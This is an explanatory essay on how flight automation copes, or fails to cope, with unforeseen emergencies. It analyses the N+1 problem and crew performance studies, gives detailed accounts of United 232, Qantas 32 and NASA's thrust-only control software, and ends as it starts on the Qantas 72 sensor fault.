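# Unanticipated Flight Emergencies and the Limits of Aircraft Automation

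## What a corner case in flight is, and what automation does now

Flight automation is the equipment that measures how an aircraft is flying and moves its controls without a pilot's input. It does most of the flying on an airliner. In *Certifiable Autonomous Flight Management for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Atkins (2011) reported that autopilots could already take an aircraft from takeoff through landing. She called them "rigid" because their designers had preferred simplicity to adaptability. She listed a jammed control surface, lost engine thrust, icing, and structural damage as events that still needed a human pilot. According to the magazine *Aerospace America*, modern airliners similarly fly themselves well until something unexpected happens and a pilot takes over.

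Engineers and pilots disagree about whether software could handle those moments too. The answer depends partly on how many kinds of surprise there are and how well people cope with them today, and neither is easy to measure.

### The layers of flight automation

Each layer of the automation runs the same loop. Sensors measure airspeed, altitude, acceleration, position and attitude (the angles the nose and wings make with the horizon). Software turns these measurements into a state estimate, a calculation of where the aircraft is, how it is moving and what condition it is in. The software compares that estimate with a target and sends a command that should reduce the difference, and then the sensors measure again. The layers differ in their targets and in how often they repeat the loop.

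The lowest layer of automation is the flight-control computers. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, where electrical signals replace the cables between the pilot's controls and the wings and tail, these computers read the position of the stick and adjust the control surfaces many times a second. The range of speed, altitude, attitude and load within which an aircraft can fly safely is called its flight envelope. The computers usually also contain envelope protection, which is software that overrides commands that would take the aircraft outside that range. For example, if a pilot pulls the nose up until the wings are about to stall, the software stops it from rising further. Airbus uses hard limits that the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing makes the controls heavier near the limit but lets the pilot push past it.

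The autopilot sits above the flight-control computers and holds a heading, altitude, speed or rate of climb, usually with an autothrottle that sets engine power. The top layer is the flight management system, which stores the route and works out speeds, fuel and when to start descending. Atkins describes it as able to devise and follow a flight plan from one airport to another.

Suppose the route requires the aircraft to cross a certain point at 10,000 feet. The flight management system calculates where the descent must begin and sends the autopilot a target path. The autopilot compares the present path with the target and commands a lower nose. The flight-control computers move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, far enough to produce that nose angle at that airspeed. Sensors then feed back the result, and each layer corrects its own error.

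All of this depends on a correct state estimate and on an aircraft that responds as its designers expected. Designers protect the estimate by installing safety-critical systems in threes, so that two good units can outvote a bad one, but this protection is incomplete. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warned that a failed sensor can set off a cascade of cockpit indications that nobody can predict. In 2008, the flight computers on Qantas flight 72 pitched the airliner's nose down in response to false data.

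Damage undermines the other assumption, because it shrinks the envelope. Atkins describes an F-16 fighter with one aileron (the wing surface that rolls the aircraft) jammed at ten degrees. It can hold steady, straight flight only at low speed. Envelope protection that still used the undamaged fighter's limits would permit speeds at which the damaged one could not fly straight.

On airliners, the software in all these layers is scripted automation, which follows rules and sequences that engineers wrote in advance. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation. Such controllers have flown mostly on experimental aircraft and drones. The two kinds of software fail differently. In a situation that no rule was written for, scripted automation applies whichever rule's conditions are met, or it disconnects and leaves the flying to the pilot. A learned controller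 produces a command for any input, including out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data or simulations it was trained on.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes the difficulty corner cases pose for these cars in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A system trained on dry and wet roads may arbitrarily treat a damp road as either one, and its training doesn't cover ice. He warns that machine learning also tends to be over-confident in such cases, which makes it hard to build a system that reliably requests help.

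### Edge cases, corner cases and N+1 problems

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a University of Michigan study for the FAA, is the fullest attempt to identify which emergencies will still need pilots. It defines an edge case as an event at the extreme of one operating variable, such as an aircraft flying at its maximum airspeed. In a corner case, several variables are near their extremes at once, but each is still within its permitted range. For example, an airliner taking off at its maximum weight, on the hottest day its manual allows and in the strongest permitted crosswind, is in a corner case although it exceeds no single limit.

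They then introduce the N+1 problem. Engineers list the n failures they can foresee and write a procedure for each. The N+1 problem is a failure that isn't on the list, either because nobody thought of it or because somebody judged it too unlikely to include. Their example is United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 that lost all three of its hydraulic systems in 1989.

That example does not fit Sarter and colleagues' own definition of a corner case, because no permitted range includes zero pressure in every hydraulic system. Most of their other "edge and corner cases" do not fit either, because a fan blade with a hidden crack is not a variable near its limit, and neither is a software defect. They define the terms strictly but use them as most people do, for any rare situation the designers did not plan for. Koopman finds the same looseness in the self-driving industry, where "edge case" usually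 means something rare or unusual. For learned systems, he proposes defining an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road.

Engineers can search for strict corner cases because the design documents list the variables and their limits, but they cannot use this method to find something the documents omit.

### Counting the combinations

Even a few flight conditions produce a large number of combinations to search. Ten conditions, such as weight, balance, altitude, airspeed, wind, icing, visibility, runway friction, fuel distribution and thrust, each with only three levels (low, normal and high), give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. One of these has everything normal. Twenty have a single condition at an extreme and are edge cases. The remaining 59,028 have two or more conditions at an extreme, and if each level lies within its permitted range,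 they are all corner cases in the strict sense. A simulator running day and night, with one hour for each combination, would need almost seven years to cover them all, or about twenty years if an eleventh condition were added.

Most of those combinations are harmless, and engineers do not test them all. They can test only the 180 cases with exactly two conditions at an extreme, but they will then miss any problem that takes three. Each component that can fail adds another condition, which increases the number of combinations. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a review for the FAA by the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, repeats the working group's warning that newer avionics are so closely integrated that manufacturers struggle to test for every failure or combination of failures,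 and so to write every procedure a pilot might need.

To deal with this, the certification rules for large airliners require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance takes to mean a probability of one in a billion or less per flight hour. According to the guidance, the historical record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that a design has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the one-in-ten-million total among them. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, any one failure with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour should occur about once in 330 years.

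Nobody can confirm a number that small by watching aircraft fly, so engineers calculate it, largely by multiplying the failure rates of parts. If each of three independent systems has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. This calculation holds only if the systems are independent. A single event that damages all three, as engine debris did on United 232, makes the result meaningless. Low estimates are also one reason failures get left off the list. Before that flight, the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all considered the loss of every hydraulic system so remote that, as Sarter and colleagues note, no procedure for it existed.

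### Skill, rules and knowledge

In 1983, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, published a framework that sorts human performance into three levels. Sarter and colleagues use it to describe what pilots do when the list doesn't cover their situation.

Skill-based performance is practised routine that needs little conscious attention, such as flying by hand in clear weather. Rule-based performance starts when something goes wrong in a familiar way. The pilot recognises the problem, such as an engine failure, recalls or looks up the matching if-then rule and carries it out, usually from a checklist. At the knowledge-based level there is no rule, so the pilot has to reason from an understanding of how the aircraft works, think of a plan, try it and watch what happens. An improvised recovery, in which a crew saves an aircraft by a method worked out during the emergency, is knowledge-based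 performance.

In 1979, Hopf-Weichel and colleagues used interviews with military pilots to sort the emergencies themselves in nearly the same way, according to a summary by Chandra and colleagues. Some emergencies are predictable, with clear cues and one trained response. In others, pilots could foresee the kind of failure but cannot decide on a response in advance, because the cues are ambiguous or several faults occur together. The rest are unforeseeable, and their cues may mislead the pilot.

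Sarter and colleagues consider skill-based tasks good candidates for automation and rule-based tasks the best suited to sharing between people and machines. They say knowledge-based tasks will probably stay with pilots for the foreseeable future. They also add to Rasmussen's scheme the adaptation of an existing rule to circumstances it does not quite fit. This may matter more in practice than invention, which is rare. In 2018, an engine on Southwest Airlines flight 1380 broke up and the debris damaged the aircraft. The checklist for landing on one engine called for the wing flaps at 15 degrees. The captain, worried about control, chose 5 degrees and added 20 knots to the approach speed, a combination on which the airline's handbook gave no guidance. Scripted automation could have executed the checklist perfectly, but it would have needed another rule to recognise that the checklist was a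 poor match for the situation.

### Fourteen rescues

The Michigan team based its conclusions on a literature review and 14 accidents, from 1988 to 2018, that ended better than expected. It found the accidents mainly in an FAA database of lessons learned and in the airmanship awards of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union. For each accident, the researchers read articles, interviews and any official report, and watched documentaries. They listed what the crew did beyond routine flying and prescribed procedure, assigned each action to a level of performance, and checked each other's assignments. Then they grouped the accidents by type of failure to find the kinds of event that will still need people.

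Many corner cases involve latent failures, defects that go unnoticed until conditions expose them. On United Airlines flight 1175 in 2018, a fan blade broke off over the Pacific because an inspector had misjudged the sign of a crack and returned the blade to service. The pilots had to work out the aircraft's condition. They obtained pictures of the engine, felt vibration in the controls and correctly inferred that debris had struck the tail. Sarter and colleagues knew of no technology that could inspect an aircraft's structure in flight. Latent software failures are harder to see because there is nothing to photograph. The team cites Qantas flight 72 as an example.

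N+1 problems are another category, and alarm floods are the last. In a tightly connected aircraft, one failure damages or disables neighbouring systems, and each raises its own alert. Some alerts require action, while others only indicate distant effects of the original fault. On Qantas flight 32 in 2010, the crew faced nearly 60 messages and chose to ignore some.

The conclusion that these events need people is partly true by definition, because an N+1 problem is one for which nobody wrote a procedure, so scripted automation has none to run. Software may still be able to help without diagnosing the fault. Aerospace America describes a test in Virginia in which NASA researchers put a model aeroplane into an unstable mode of flight. The aircraft pitched up and down for less than two seconds, then levelled off with no human help. An emergency can also require deciding where to take the aircraft,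 which is a larger task than steadying it.

For learned systems, Sarter and colleagues rely on a 2021 article about artificial intelligence in general. In it, Toews argued that such systems lack common sense, do not keep learning once deployed, do not understand cause and effect, and cannot reason ethically. This is the weakest part of their case and has dated fastest. Some of these abilities also matter little for basic control tasks, since a system can hold the wings level without ethical reasoning. Sarter and colleagues point out that the experiments on smaller crews tested existing tools, which were less advanced than those that advocates of smaller crews have in mind.

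### How often crews succeed

The larger problem is that the team picked accidents because the crews had done well, so the sample cannot show how often crews do well. The team could have found fourteen rescues in thirty years whether pilots saved nearly every stricken aircraft or only one in ten. The team also acknowledged leaving out the crews' mistakes, because it was studying their positive contribution. For example, US accident investigators found that the pilots of Aloha Airlines flight 243, which lost about 18 feet of its cabin skin in 1988, had descended at a speed that showed they had not considered the appropriate checklist. The method section mentions this finding, but the tally does not include it.

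Half of the 14 crews had help from extra pilots who happened to be aboard, and Captain Alfred Haynes of United 232 ranked luck as the most important factor in the outcome of his landing. Both facts suggest that a normal crew of two cannot be relied on for such feats.

Sarter and colleagues offer a partial remedy by comparing five flights that lost both engines. Three are from the set of rescues, and the other two ended badly.

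| Flight | How the engines stopped | Height | Captain's flight hours | Deaths / people aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | Water from a thunderstorm | 16,500 ft | 13,410 | 0 / 45 |
| Air Transat 236 | Fuel leak | 39,000 and 33,000 ft | 16,800 | 0 / 306 |
| SAS 751 | Ice, just after takeoff | about 3,000 ft | 8,020 | 0 / 129 |
| Tuninter 1153 | Fuel ran out; wrong gauges fitted | 23,000 and 22,000 ft | 7,182 | 16 / 39 |
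| TransAsia 235 | One failed; crew shut down the other | about 1,500 ft | 4,914 | 43 / 58 |

The team attributes the successful outcomes to crews who communicated well and stayed calm. On Tuninter 1153, a controller with poor English needed requests repeated, and one pilot began to pray. On TransAsia 235, the pilots acted without cross-checking and delayed their distress call until about a minute before the crash. This explanation may be right, but whoever judged the communication already knew how each flight had ended. Other explanations fit too. The three most experienced captains flew the three flights that ended better, which would happen by chance one time in ten. Some crews were also high enough to have minutes to respond, while others had only seconds, although Tuninter 1153 glided for 16 minutes and still came down in the sea.

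TransAsia 235 is the most telling of the five because its emergency began as an ordinary one, the failure of a single engine, which pilots train for and a checklist covers. The crew misread the problem and shut down the working engine. They caused the double failure at the rule-based level, where a procedure existed.

Part of the reason may be startle and surprise, which the team treats as separate reactions. Startle is an involuntary reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang. It usually disrupts movement for 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, but it can narrow attention and impair thinking for 30 seconds, sometimes 60. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a pilot expects and what the instruments show. It generally lasts longer than startle and can leave the pilot confused and unable to remember procedures. In one simulator study the team cites, startled pilots began a missed approach about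 five seconds late on average, regardless of age or experience. TransAsia 235 lost an engine 37 seconds after takeoff, when it was so low that 30 seconds of impaired thinking would use up most of the time available to respond.

Airlines can train pilots for this to some extent. Sarter and colleagues report that a short memory aid (calm down, observe, outline, lead) improved pilots' decisions in simulated emergencies, though some pilots found it too elaborate to use when startled. The Dutch research institute NLR and the airline KLM, working for the European aviation regulator EASA, built a similar technique into a normal training session and tried it on forty KLM pilots.

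Broader studies of crew performance give mixed answers, in part because they define a good response differently. Roelen and Wever's study of 476 accidents from the 1990s, reviewed by Chandra and colleagues, found inappropriate crew responses to system failures in 25 percent of cases on older aircraft and 4 percent on the latest. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that crews respond better on newer aircraft, because Roelen and Wever counted any departure from the manufacturer's procedure as inappropriate, while the Michigan team counted such departures as contributions to safety. By Roelen and Wever's stricter standard, the flap setting on Southwest 1380 could count as an error. Burian and Barshi examined 107 reports that flight crews had filed about abnormal events, and judged that the crews had handled 25 of the events well. Crews mostly coped with emergencies they had trained for,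 but were often ill prepared for others. Pilots have more reason to file a report when something has gone wrong, so this sample is probably as biased towards failure as the Michigan sample is towards success.

Data from routine flights avoid both biases because nobody selects the flights by outcome. Cockpit observers in safety audits found that malfunctions posed a threat to managing the flight path on 20 percent of normal flights, a figure that Chandra and colleagues take from the 2013 working group. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) turns this into a claim that pilots "intervene to manage aircraft malfunctions" on a fifth of flights. It also cites about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every accident between 2007 and 2016. Multiplying the two figures gives about 126,000 flights with a malfunction for each flight that ended in an accident.

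The ratio shows that crews and aircraft together absorb a great many faults, but it greatly overstates the number of times pilots rescued an aircraft. The audits recorded that a malfunction was a threat, but not whether a pilot's action prevented a crash, and many of the faults may have been minor ones with a checklist that software could have run. Measuring the pilots' contribution would require knowing what each aircraft would have done if nobody had intervened, which an observer in the cockpit cannot record.

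## United 232 and Qantas 32: crews that worked beyond their procedures

Re-flying an emergency in a simulator can help show how much its crew contributed. Pilots have done this for United Airlines flight 232 (1989) and Qantas flight 32 (2010). On both flights, an engine burst and threw metal through the aircraft. The United crew had no procedure for what followed. The Qantas crew had many procedures to complete, and working through them took 50 minutes.

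### How one engine disabled three hydraulic systems

A DC-10 has an engine under each wing and a third in the tail. Its three separate hydraulic systems pump fluid through pipes to the actuators that move its control surfaces, and one system is enough to fly and land. *United Airlines Flight 232, McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, Sioux Gateway Airport* (1990), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, describes how the designers had kept the systems apart. Each drew power from a different engine and had two pumps. If an engine stopped, a motor could transfer power from another system without mixing the fluids. If all the engine-driven pumps failed, the crew could lower a wind-driven generator to run an electric pump. The systems' pipes also took different routes through the aircraft.

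These backups could restore pressure but could not replace lost fluid. All three hydraulic systems also had to reach the elevators and rudder in the tail, where the third engine was mounted.

On July 19, 1989, United 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Denver to Chicago with 296 people aboard when the fan disk in its tail engine broke apart. The disk is the titanium hub that holds the large blades at the front of the engine. The metal had contained a flaw since its manufacture, and a crack had grown from the flaw over more than 15,000 flights. Inspectors had passed the disk six times. The engine maker estimated that the crack was already about half an inch long at the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident. The NTSB named the airline's inspection process as the probable cause, so human error contributed heavily to the emergency.

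Fragments of the fan cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems in the right half of the horizontal tail. Investigators found traces of titanium on the broken ends, and nothing else in that part of the aircraft contained titanium. The remaining system's pumps were mounted on the engine, and the bursting fan tore parts of that system away. About a minute later, the control surfaces had stopped moving. The DC-10 had no cables or levers that would let a pilot move them without hydraulic power.

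United 232's crew had no procedure for losing all three hydraulic systems because such a failure had seemed too unlikely. The closest they had trained for was losing two. The NTSB found precedents, however. Between 1976 and 1983, engines on transport aircraft threw out parts 203 times, causing significant or severe damage in about one in eight cases. In 1981, the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011 lost its fan, which disabled three of the aircraft's four hydraulic systems. In 1985, a Boeing 747 in Japan lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a badly repaired bulkhead gave way. The crew tried to steer with the engines, but the plane crashed, killing more than 500 people.

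So total hydraulic failure, the standard example of an N+1 problem, had already happened on another type of aircraft from a different cause, but nobody had added it to the DC-10's list.

### Steering and climbing with two throttles

While the crew was running the checklist for a failed engine, the flight engineer saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The first officer reported that he could not control the aircraft, which was descending in a right turn. Captain Haynes reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. The crew lowered the wind-driven generator, but this had no effect. They radioed the airline's maintenance centre, but the engineers there had nothing to add. An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling in first class offered to help, and Haynes had him operate the throttles. He used one hand for each, because the damaged aircraft kept pulling to the right and the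 two engines needed different settings.

Thrust steers an airliner indirectly. More power on the right engine pushes the nose to the left. Because the wings are swept back, the right wing then meets the air more squarely than the left and produces more lift. The aircraft banks left and begins to turn.

Controlling altitude was harder. Lift depends on airspeed and the angle at which the wing meets the air. Pilots normally set that angle with the elevators and the adjustable horizontal tail. When neither can move, the angle stays nearly constant, and lift equals weight at only one airspeed, called the trim speed.

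Suppose the pilot now adds thrust to climb. The engines take several seconds to speed up, and the extra thrust accelerates a heavy aircraft gradually. As the speed rises above the trim speed, lift exceeds weight and the flight path curves upwards. Climbing then slows the aircraft, but it is still above its trim speed when it reaches the climb angle the pilot wanted, so the path keeps getting steeper. Eventually the speed drops below the trim speed, lift falls short of weight, and the path curves downwards. The climb turns into a descent, the aircraft accelerates past its trim speed again, and the cycle repeats.

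Engineers call this motion the phugoid, and drag weakens it only slowly. According to the NTSB, one cycle takes about a minute on a large jet, and a pilot with working elevators suppresses it without noticing.

A simplified calculation shows why this made landing so difficult. If the wing's angle to the air stays fixed and drag does not change, the length of one cycle is

P = π√2 × V / g,

where V is the airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 215 knots, the average speed of United 232 just before touchdown, P is about 50 seconds. If the pilot increases thrust by an amount ΔT on an aircraft of weight W, the climb angle (in radians) changes over time t by

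(ΔT / W) × (1 − cos(2πt / P)).

If the cycle lasts one minute, the aircraft takes 15 seconds to reach the climb angle that the extra thrust can sustain. It reaches twice that angle at 30 seconds and returns to its original angle at 60. Elevators can change the climb angle in a few seconds. The NTSB estimated that thrust changes on United 232 took as much as 20 to 40 seconds to have their full effect, so the crew had to make any correction for the landing at least that far ahead.

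The obvious correction, adding power whenever the aircraft descends and reducing it whenever it climbs, does not work either. In the same model, it makes the swings come faster but no smaller, and when the engines' delay is included, the swings grow. To damp them, the pilot has to respond to speed, reducing power near the bottom of each dive, when the aircraft is fastest, and adding it near the top of each climb, when it is slowest. Close to the ground, that can mean reducing power when the aircraft is at its lowest. The crew also had to make these corrections with the same two throttles they were using to keep the wings level.

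The crew kept this up for 44 minutes. They had intended to land on a 9,000-foot runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but were lined up with a closed runway of about 6,600 feet and continued toward it because turning left was so difficult. In the last 20 seconds, the aircraft was descending at 1,620 feet per minute. At about 100 feet, the nose began to drop and the right wing fell. Haynes called for the throttles to be closed, but the instructor answered that he couldn't close them without losing control. The right wingtip struck the runway, and the aircraft rolled over, broke up and burned. The official death toll was 111. Another passenger died of his injuries 31 days later, leaving 184 survivors.

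### Other pilots in the simulator

The NTSB had a DC-10 simulator programmed to behave like the damaged aircraft and checked it against the flight recorder data. Airline captains, instructors and factory test pilots tried to land it. They could generally control speed, touchdown point, direction, attitude or rate of descent separately, but controlling all five at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The investigators concluded that training would not help and that nobody could have landed this aircraft successfully on a runway. They wrote that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

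Comparing the crew with other qualified pilots in the same situation supports their reputation better than the outcome alone could. It also shows a limit of improvisation. The crew quickly worked out which controls still had an effect, but neither they nor the pilots in the simulator could use those controls precisely enough to land safely.

In 1990, after the United 232 accident, the FAA ordered a shutoff valve for one of the DC-10's hydraulic systems. The valve stops the flow to the tail when a sensor detects that the fluid in the reservoir has fallen below a set level. Enough fluid remains to move several ailerons, and to move the horizontal tail at half its normal speed. This is about the simplest kind of scripted automation, a single if-then rule, and it acts before a crew has had time to understand what has happened. It would have given the crew of United 232 far more control than they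 had, though it does not protect against every way of losing fluid.

### Software that flies by thrust

In 1989, NASA began working on the more general problem of landing an aircraft with no control surfaces. It did so because the loss of flight controls had caused some 1,200 deaths in about ten civilian and military accidents and incidents over 20 years (NASA, 2001). In the resulting system, Propulsion Controlled Aircraft, the pilot chose the flight path and a computer controlled the throttles. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine et al., 1996) describes how the software combined the pilot's commands for flight path and track with measurements of the aircraft's motion, and adjusted the engines accordingly. A feedback loop can routinely make the small, well-timed corrections that are difficult for a person looking at a dial.

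The engineers first tried the software on an F-15 fighter. Kolano reported in FlightGlobal that the NASA test pilot Gordon Fullerton needed practice just to cruise safely when he moved the throttles by hand, and that the programme's team considered a safe manual landing unlikely. In April 1993, the F-15 landed safely with the software engaged. This is good evidence for the software because it compares manual and automatic control on the same type of aircraft.

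The next aircraft was an MD-11, an airliner developed from the DC-10. Fullerton landed it twice on August 29, 1995, and NASA described these as the first landings of a transport aircraft under engine power alone. He flew with the ordinary autopilot knobs. Warwick, also writing for FlightGlobal, explained that the vertical-speed knob changed the thrust of both wing engines together and the heading knob changed the difference between them. According to Kolano, the MD-11 needed no new hardware, only changes to the software of one flight-control computer and the engine controls. *Flight-Test Results of Propulsion-Only Emergency Control System on MD-11 Airplane* reports that the programme went on to complete four landings without moving any control surface.

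That is a small number of landings, and the system needs at least two working engines. The tests also did not reproduce all the conditions that made United 232 so hard to fly. In the tests reported in Burken, Maine and colleagues' *Longitudinal Emergency Control System Using Thrust Modulation Demonstrated on an MD-11 Airplane*, the control surfaces were locked, but the MD-11 had no holes in its tail and no constant pull to one side. No one knows whether the software could have landed the damaged DC-10.

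No airliner is known to have entered service with the software. Interest revived after a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo jet in November 2003, according to Defense Daily's *system enables safe landings with total failure of normal flight controls*, but by then the software was nearly a decade old. The DHL crew lost all hydraulic pressure over Baghdad and landed there by working the throttles by hand. The NTSB's pessimistic conclusion therefore applies to one badly damaged DC-10, not to every aircraft without hydraulics. Airlines never bought the system, most likely because total hydraulic failure is rare and devices such as the shutoff valve make it even rarer.

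Sarter and colleagues expect N+1 problems to remain the pilots' work. NASA's tests are evidence against the stronger claim that machines cannot handle such events. The software did not need to identify why the controls had failed. A burst fan disk, a broken bulkhead and a missile can all leave an aircraft with running engines and unresponsive control surfaces, and engineers can design one controller for that condition. Because they can prepare for an effect without listing every cause, fewer failures are unmanageable for software than the number of possible causes suggests.

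The order of events supports a weaker version of the claim. NASA began its work after hundreds of people had died in aircraft that lost their controls. An ordinary autopilot in 1989 could only have disconnected or sent commands to surfaces that no longer moved. Somebody aboard had to discover that the engines could still steer the plane, and Haynes did so within minutes. NASA's software took over only the instructor's job at the throttles. A pilot would still have had to choose Sioux City, decide when to dump fuel, and accept the closed runway.

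### Sixty messages from one fault

On Qantas 32, an Airbus A380, enough of the controls survived for the autopilot to keep flying the aircraft. The crew's main difficulty was finding out what else still worked.

Qantas 32 left Singapore for Sydney on November 4, 2010, with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after takeoff, at 7,000 feet, the inner left engine burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the failure to a machining error that had left the wall of an oil pipe too thin (*In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia*, 2013). The pipe cracked, the oil caught fire, and a turbine disc separated from its shaft, sped up and broke into three main pieces. One piece went through the left wing and a fuel tank and cut a bundle of wires at the front of the wing. Another cut a bundle under the fuselage that included backup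 wires for some of the same systems. About 650 wires were damaged. As on United 232, running the backups along a separate route had not protected them, and the damage exceeded that predicted in regulators' guidance for engine bursts.

The A380's monitoring system, ECAM, displays a message for each fault it detects, along with the steps of the matching procedure. The first message was for an overheated turbine, and the procedure was to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During that wait a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message came back and the 30 seconds started again. The crew shut the engine down and tried each of its two extinguishers twice, but the display never confirmed a discharge. An inspection after the flight showed that one extinguisher had discharged. Cut wires had stopped the other and had also prevented the display from showing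 the state of either.

This began the alarm flood of nearly 60 messages that Sarter and colleagues describe. Engineers write most procedures for one fault on an otherwise working aircraft, so a step that is correct alone may be wrong after dozens of other faults. Some messages made the damage appear worse than it was. One indicated that the aircraft had lost its envelope protections, but the ATSB found that it had lost only the function that automatically applies full thrust near a stall.

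The captain judged that the aircraft was controllable and had ample fuel, so he circled near Singapore while the crew dealt with the messages. This took about 50 minutes, a little under a minute per message. He left the autopilot on for most of that time, and the first officer worked through the procedures.

The flood of alerts also hid useful information. Cabin crew could see damage to the left wing and fuel streaming from it, and they used the emergency line to call the cockpit. The pilots mistook the call's horn for another ECAM alert and cancelled it. They learned how bad the leak was when the second officer went to look and a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger showed him the tail camera's picture on the seat-back screens.

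The second officer, a relief pilot, could leave the cockpit because four other pilots remained: the captain, the first officer, a captain training to assess other pilots, and that captain's supervisor. The five had more than 72,000 flying hours between them. The extra pilots gathered information and worked on the landing calculations while the captain and first officer flew and ran the procedures. A crew of two would have had to do these tasks one after another while fuel leaked.

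A computer could have run every procedure far faster than five pilots, but on this flight the speed would have helped only if the steps were safe to carry out. Their safety was most doubtful for the fuel system.

### Moving fuel towards a leak

Early in the emergency, the crew started a fuel transfer that was part of the procedure for the failed engine. According to the ATSB, when a series of fuel messages appeared later, they decided against further transfers because they no longer trusted the fuel system. In a widely told version of the flight, one of the messages was an instruction to correct an imbalance by moving fuel from the intact right wing into the leaking left one.

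Fuel is heavy, so an aircraft with much more of it on one side tends to roll that way. The rule is therefore to move fuel from the heavier wing to the lighter one until they match. This works when the engines have burned fuel unevenly, because the transferred fuel stays aboard.

With a leak, the same rule wastes fuel. In a hypothetical example that ignores what the engines burn, each wing starts with 40 tonnes and the left one leaks 10 tonnes an hour. After an hour the left wing holds 30 tonnes, and the rule moves 5 tonnes across, leaving 35 in each. After another hour and transfer, each wing holds 30. If this continues, the leak can drain both wings, whereas keeping the two sides separate limits the loss to the 40 tonnes that began in the left wing.

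A system following the checklist literally would have opened the valves, treated the problem as solved once the fuel quantities matched, and repeated the process when the imbalance returned. The damage to Qantas 32 had also disabled many of the valves and pumps, so the commands might have moved less fuel than intended, or none.

By refusing the transfer, the crew accepted a lopsided aircraft. In 2011, Airbus reproduced the flight in a simulator, with one of the Qantas pilots taking part, and tested a range of fuel imbalances. The pilots kept control in all of them and rated the effect on handling as "minor". The crew did not have that result during the flight and had to judge the risk from how the aircraft was flying.

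Engineers could write a better rule, in which software subtracts the fuel burned from the fuel loaded, compares the result with the gauges, and blocks any transfer if fuel is missing. The rule would need reliable measurements, but the burst had degraded the A380's fuel-measuring system, and the crew's clearest evidence came from a window and a camera.

People do not always make this check either. In 2001, the crew of Air Transat 236 responded to a fuel imbalance from memory by opening the valve between the two sides. This fed good fuel to a leak, which the written checklist had warned was possible. Both engines stopped, and the crew had to glide to a landing in the Azores. Software that followed the whole checklist and could test for a leak would have done better.

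### Testing the aircraft and calculating the landing

Before leaving the holding pattern, the captain of Qantas 32 switched off the autopilot and tested the controls by hand. The crew repeated these checks each time they changed the aircraft's configuration for landing. The limits in the manual were for an undamaged A380, but testing at a height that left room to recover let the crew measure how the damaged aircraft would respond without first diagnosing every fault.

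They also needed to know whether they could stop on a 4,000-metre runway. The leading-edge slats, which help the aircraft fly slowly, were not working, and neither were some of the brakes and spoilers. The A380's software calculated landing distance by multiplying the normal figure by a factor for each failed system. The pilots entered nine failures and the maximum permitted landing weight, 391 tonnes. The software returned "no result" because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. They tried again with the actual weight, about 41 tonnes higher, and the software calculated that they could land with 100 metres to spare.

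A heavier aircraft should need more runway, and the ATSB traced the opposite result to a safety margin for variations in pilots' technique. At or below the maximum landing weight, the software applied this margin once for every failed system, but above that weight it applied it only once. If the margin were 5 percent, for example, applying it nine times instead of once would lengthen the calculated landing distance by 55 percent instead of 5 percent. Entering the true weight was a natural next step, and it happened to avoid the flaw. An automated system that stopped at the first result would have ruled out a runway that was long enough.

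Automation also helped on the approach. The autopilot flew much of it but disconnected twice, and the captain left it off after the second disconnection, at about 800 feet. Alerts at about 1,000 and 360 feet warned that the aircraft was becoming too slow, and he added thrust each time. Airbus later confirmed that these warnings were genuine. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

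The stopping margin was larger than it looked. Airbus calculated that the aircraft could have stopped in 2,300 metres with maximum braking throughout, and in the simulator it stopped with at least 1,000 metres left. The ATSB concluded that the A380 had remained capable of safe flight and landing, and that its crew had acted as a competent team following standard procedures. This makes Qantas 32 weaker evidence than United 232 for the need to improvise. The crew mostly followed ordinary procedures, carefully and under a heavy workload, and rarely departed from them.

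One of their hardest decisions came after the aircraft had stopped. Fuel was pouring from the left wing near brakes that had reached 900°C, and the outer left engine would not shut down because of damage to its fuel valves. The captain could order everyone down the escape slides at once or keep them aboard while firefighters covered the fuel with foam. Using the slides could also injure people. In a US study of evacuations that the ATSB cites, 8 percent of people were hurt, which would be about 35 of the 440 passengers on Qantas 32. He kept them aboard, with cabin crew at the doors ready to release the slides if a fire started. The passengers began to leave by stairs on the right side about 50 minutes after landing, and the last got off an hour later. None of them were injured. The engine ran for about three hours, until firefighters stopped it with foam.

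## Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230: flight computers that acted on bad data

Qantas flight 72 (2008) and JetBlue flight 1230 (2025) were cruising in smooth air, with their engines, wings and control surfaces intact, when their flight computers pushed the nose down. Both were Airbus fly-by-wire airliners with spare computers and sensors meant to keep one faulty unit from causing this.

### Three measurements of one angle

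The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On an Airbus A330 it is usually 2 or 3 degrees in cruise. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's envelope protection does this automatically, so a false high reading can cause it to push the nose down when the aircraft is flying normally.

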